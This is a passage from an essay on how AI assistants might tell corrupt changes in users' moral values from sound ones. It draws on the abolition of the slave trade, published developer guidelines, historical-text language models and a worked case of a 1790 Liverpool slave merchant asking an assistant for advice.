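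The classifier would wrongly flag someone who gave up a good value under pressure. Suppose a chatbot persuades a planter's daughter that slavery is wrong. Her family is furious, and she comes back to complain that the chatbot talked her into something that isn't who she is. Her complaint is almost identical to one of the classifier's examples of real distortion: "You made me think X was okay, but it's not who I am".

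The study still makes some judgments about what people value. Its first stage drops conversations where users show malicious intent, because Sharma and his co-authors don't think an assistant should empower harmful aims. That is sensible, but a Georgia slaveholder in 1850 would have considered a request for help hiding a runaway slave malicious.

### What developers tell their assistants

Developers also publish rules for how their assistants may influence people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells it not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. It adds a process test: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Its test for dependence is closer to informed endorsement, accepting reliance that a person would approve of on reflection.

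OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbids the assistant from steering users towards its own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts. The first version, from May 2024, went further and said the assistant shouldn't try to change anyone's mind.

Both companies also want their assistants to show restraint on disputed moral questions. By default, Claude doesn't volunteer opinions on issues such as abortion, where informed people disagree because their values differ. Anthropic points out that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. OpenAI asks its assistant to describe the significant positions fairly.

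Either assistant will say that slavery was wrong, because hardly anyone now disputes it. In 1790, informed people in Britain did dispute it, so an assistant under the same rules would have described both positions without giving its own opinion. This restraint protects people from the assistant's mistakes on contested questions, but it also deprives them of its help when it is right.

### Training models on the past

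Qiu and colleagues built ProgressGym from nine centuries of text. In its most ambitious exercise, an AI system and a model that stands in for the people of one century influence each other. The system scores well if the simulated people's values end up close to those of later centuries.

This makes the direction of history a training target, although Qiu and colleagues call their approach value-neutral because they don't say in advance where history should go. They tested two methods for projecting values forward. The simpler one did worse than both the more complex one and just keeping up with current values, though they call these results exploratory.

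Another weakness is that Qiu and colleagues made the stand-ins for past people by further training Llama 3, a modern model that had already learned from text about abolition, Hitler and later events. They report that the stand-ins reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

Other teams have since trained models from scratch on only old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which uses Polish text from before 1918, explains that such a model has an advantage over a modern one imitating the past because it has no later knowledge to suppress. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used English text from 1700 to 1913. To teach their model to follow instructions, they used answers containing only words from the old documents and a short list of common words such as "the".

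Later knowledge is hard to keep out of models trained on historical texts. Luo and colleagues note that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie, a larger model with a cutoff of 1930, could name the man who was American president in 1936.

If researchers can stop such leaks, these models might help to score tests of value corruption. Human testers can't forget how Nazism ended. A researcher could instead describe how a German schoolteacher changed her mind and ask a model whose training text ends in 1930 to apply a fixed rule to her case. The model's answer could not depend on knowledge of the Holocaust.

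An AI system that applies such tests could still depend on the opinions of 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) put twelve moral questions, adapted from old opinion surveys, to Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One was about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support her. Each model had to call the situation good, bad or neither, and give a reason.

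The researchers then asked 240 people in Britain and the United States to talk to one of the models and guess its answers. Those who talked to Talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest from 5.5 to 4.7 out of 7. With GPT-5.5, the rating fell only from 5.5 to 5.4. Talking to a model like Talkie may therefore reduce nostalgia. But Yakura and colleagues warn that such a model can't establish what people of the time believed. Nearly all the text that Luo and colleagues used came from library books, and enslaved people wrote very few of them.

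*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looks at what happens when people and AI systems keep learning from each other. In its mathematical model, *N* agents try to estimate something that has a true value, and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much people and AI trust each other. The outcome changes at the point where

(*N* − 1) λ₁λ₂ = 1.

When the left-hand side was 0.9, the group's belief moved towards the truth. When it was 1.1, the group settled on a false belief in all 15 simulated runs. Larger groups reach the threshold between these outcomes with less trust. With 101 agents, trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough, and with 10,001 agents, 0.01 is enough.

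Moral questions may not have a true value in this sense, and real people's trust in a chatbot isn't fixed. The model still suggests a danger in having a system that everyone uses apply a single test of value corruption. The system would discourage some changes in values and then learn from those same people, whose agreement with the test would look like evidence that it was right.

### How strict should a test be?

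A lax test that passes anyone content with their new values would have passed most of the Hitler Youth, and a strict one that flags any change made under social pressure would have flagged many abolitionists. Slowing the abolitionists down would have done harm, since British ships were carrying about 40,000 captives a year in the 1790s.

A test can look accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1,000 users change their minds about a moral question after talking to an assistant, and 50 of those changes are corrupt. A test that catches 90 per cent of the corrupt changes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound ones will flag 45 corrupt changes and 95 sound ones. If the developer makes the test stricter, it might catch 49 of the corrupt changes but wrongly flag 30 per cent of the sound ones, which is 285, up from 95.

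How strict to be depends on how bad each error is. If *p* is the probability that a change is corrupt, *M* the harm of a miss and *F* the harm of a false alarm, the system should flag the change when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag anything with more than a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. If the two are equally bad, the threshold should be 50 per cent. The formula doesn't determine the harm of a false alarm (*F*) or of a miss (*M*), so someone has to judge them. A planter, for example, would have put *F* close to zero, because he would have said that shielding people from abolitionists did hardly any harm.

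The harm of a false alarm also depends on what the system does next. If a system had refused to discuss slavery with Clarkson, the movement might have lost one of its best organisers. Suggesting that he hear a merchant's views would have taken up only an afternoon of his time. A system that responds this mildly can apply strict criteria because its false alarms do little harm. But a mild response might not have done much for the clerk in Hamburg, who had heard the other side for years.

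Scale makes both errors worse. In the past, if one priest sent a doubter away, the doubter could try another, who might make different mistakes. If a few AI systems advise most people and apply the same test, they will all send the same doubters away.

### Advice for a slave trader

James Holt, an invented merchant, owns a share in a Liverpool slave ship in 1790. He has made money from the trade for fifteen years. He recently saw the abolitionists' printed diagram of captives packed into the hold of the ship *Brookes*, and he is sleeping badly. His partners want to send their ship out again in the spring for 300 more people. He asks an AI assistant whether his doubts are good sense or weakness.

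If the assistant relies on prior endorsement, it will notice that Holt at 25 would have despised these doubts, and might help him get over them. It can't use later endorsement as a historian could, because it has to respond before Holt has changed his mind. The self-interest test does better. Holt would lose money by leaving the trade, so his doubts aren't suspect, but his old belief that the trade is harmless is, because the trade paid for his house.

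The assistant could tell Holt flatly that the trade is wrong and that he must sell his share. The classifier's instructions in *Who's in Charge?* can give a moderate rating to a single very confident answer about a high-stakes decision. Asking Holt what matters most to him would be safer by that standard, but he might say that it is his children's inheritance. A standard that protects only the authenticity of the user's values does not protect the 300 people his ship would carry, because they are not users of the assistant.

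A better answer would start with claims Holt can check. His partners say the trade trains sailors for the navy, but Clarkson has collected crew lists showing that sailors die on slave ships far more often than in other trades. The partners also say the captives are prisoners of war who would otherwise have been killed, but Olaudah Equiano's book, published the year before, describes kidnappers taking him from his home as a child. The assistant could point out that nearly everyone who has told Holt the trade is harmless makes a living from it. It should also give him the merchants' best argument, that France would carry the captives if Britain stopped.

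If Holt then asks the assistant for its own view, a plain answer with reasons seems better than silence. But an assistant trained on the printed books of 1790 would have read far more by traders and planters than by the people they had enslaved, and it might answer that he should sail. Holt should therefore be able to check its reasons. Even good reasons might not be enough, since John Newton had seen for himself everything in the diagram and still made further voyages.

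### Changes that people can undo

Holt could also put off the voyage. If his doubts turn out to be nerves, the ship can sail next year, but if he sails now and sells people in Jamaica, almost none of them will ever get home. Someone who isn't sure which values are right should favour changes that people can reverse, because these leave the most room to correct a mistake. Americans could undo Prohibition but not Carrie Buck's sterilisation. Anthropic uses similar reasoning about AI in general in its constitution, where it says it doesn't expect the arrival of powerful AI to go perfectly but hopes that people will at least be in a good position to correct their errors.

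But the assistant could apply the same principle to Holt's opinions instead of his ship. It could advise him to keep his present view until he is certain, since he can always leave the trade later, and he would then sail. Whether he sails depends on whose losses the assistant counts as permanent.

Critics can object that a preference for reversible changes protects the existing order, because people see the risks of reform more easily than the harm of waiting. The apprenticeship scheme of 1833, for example, was a cautious step that kept the people it was supposed to free in unpaid work for years. Some good reforms are also hard to reverse by design. Once women have the vote, they can use it to keep the vote. A test that favored reversible changes would count this against women's suffrage, although it is one of the reform's merits.

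The best reply is to judge the existing order by the same standard. Slavery bound a woman for life and her children after her, so it was about as irreversible as an institution can be. On this view, an AI system should protect people's ability to reopen a question rather than the values they currently hold. Abolition and votes for women pass this test because they let more people take part in later decisions, while Nazism fails it. Some permanent rules can also pass. Since 1949 the German constitution has forbidden any amendment that gives up its basic principles of human dignity and democracy, which closes one question so that Germans can keep debating the others.

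The system would still have to decide who is entitled to reopen a question. An AI system in 1790 that counted only people who could petition Parliament would have left out the enslaved people in the hold of Holt's ship.
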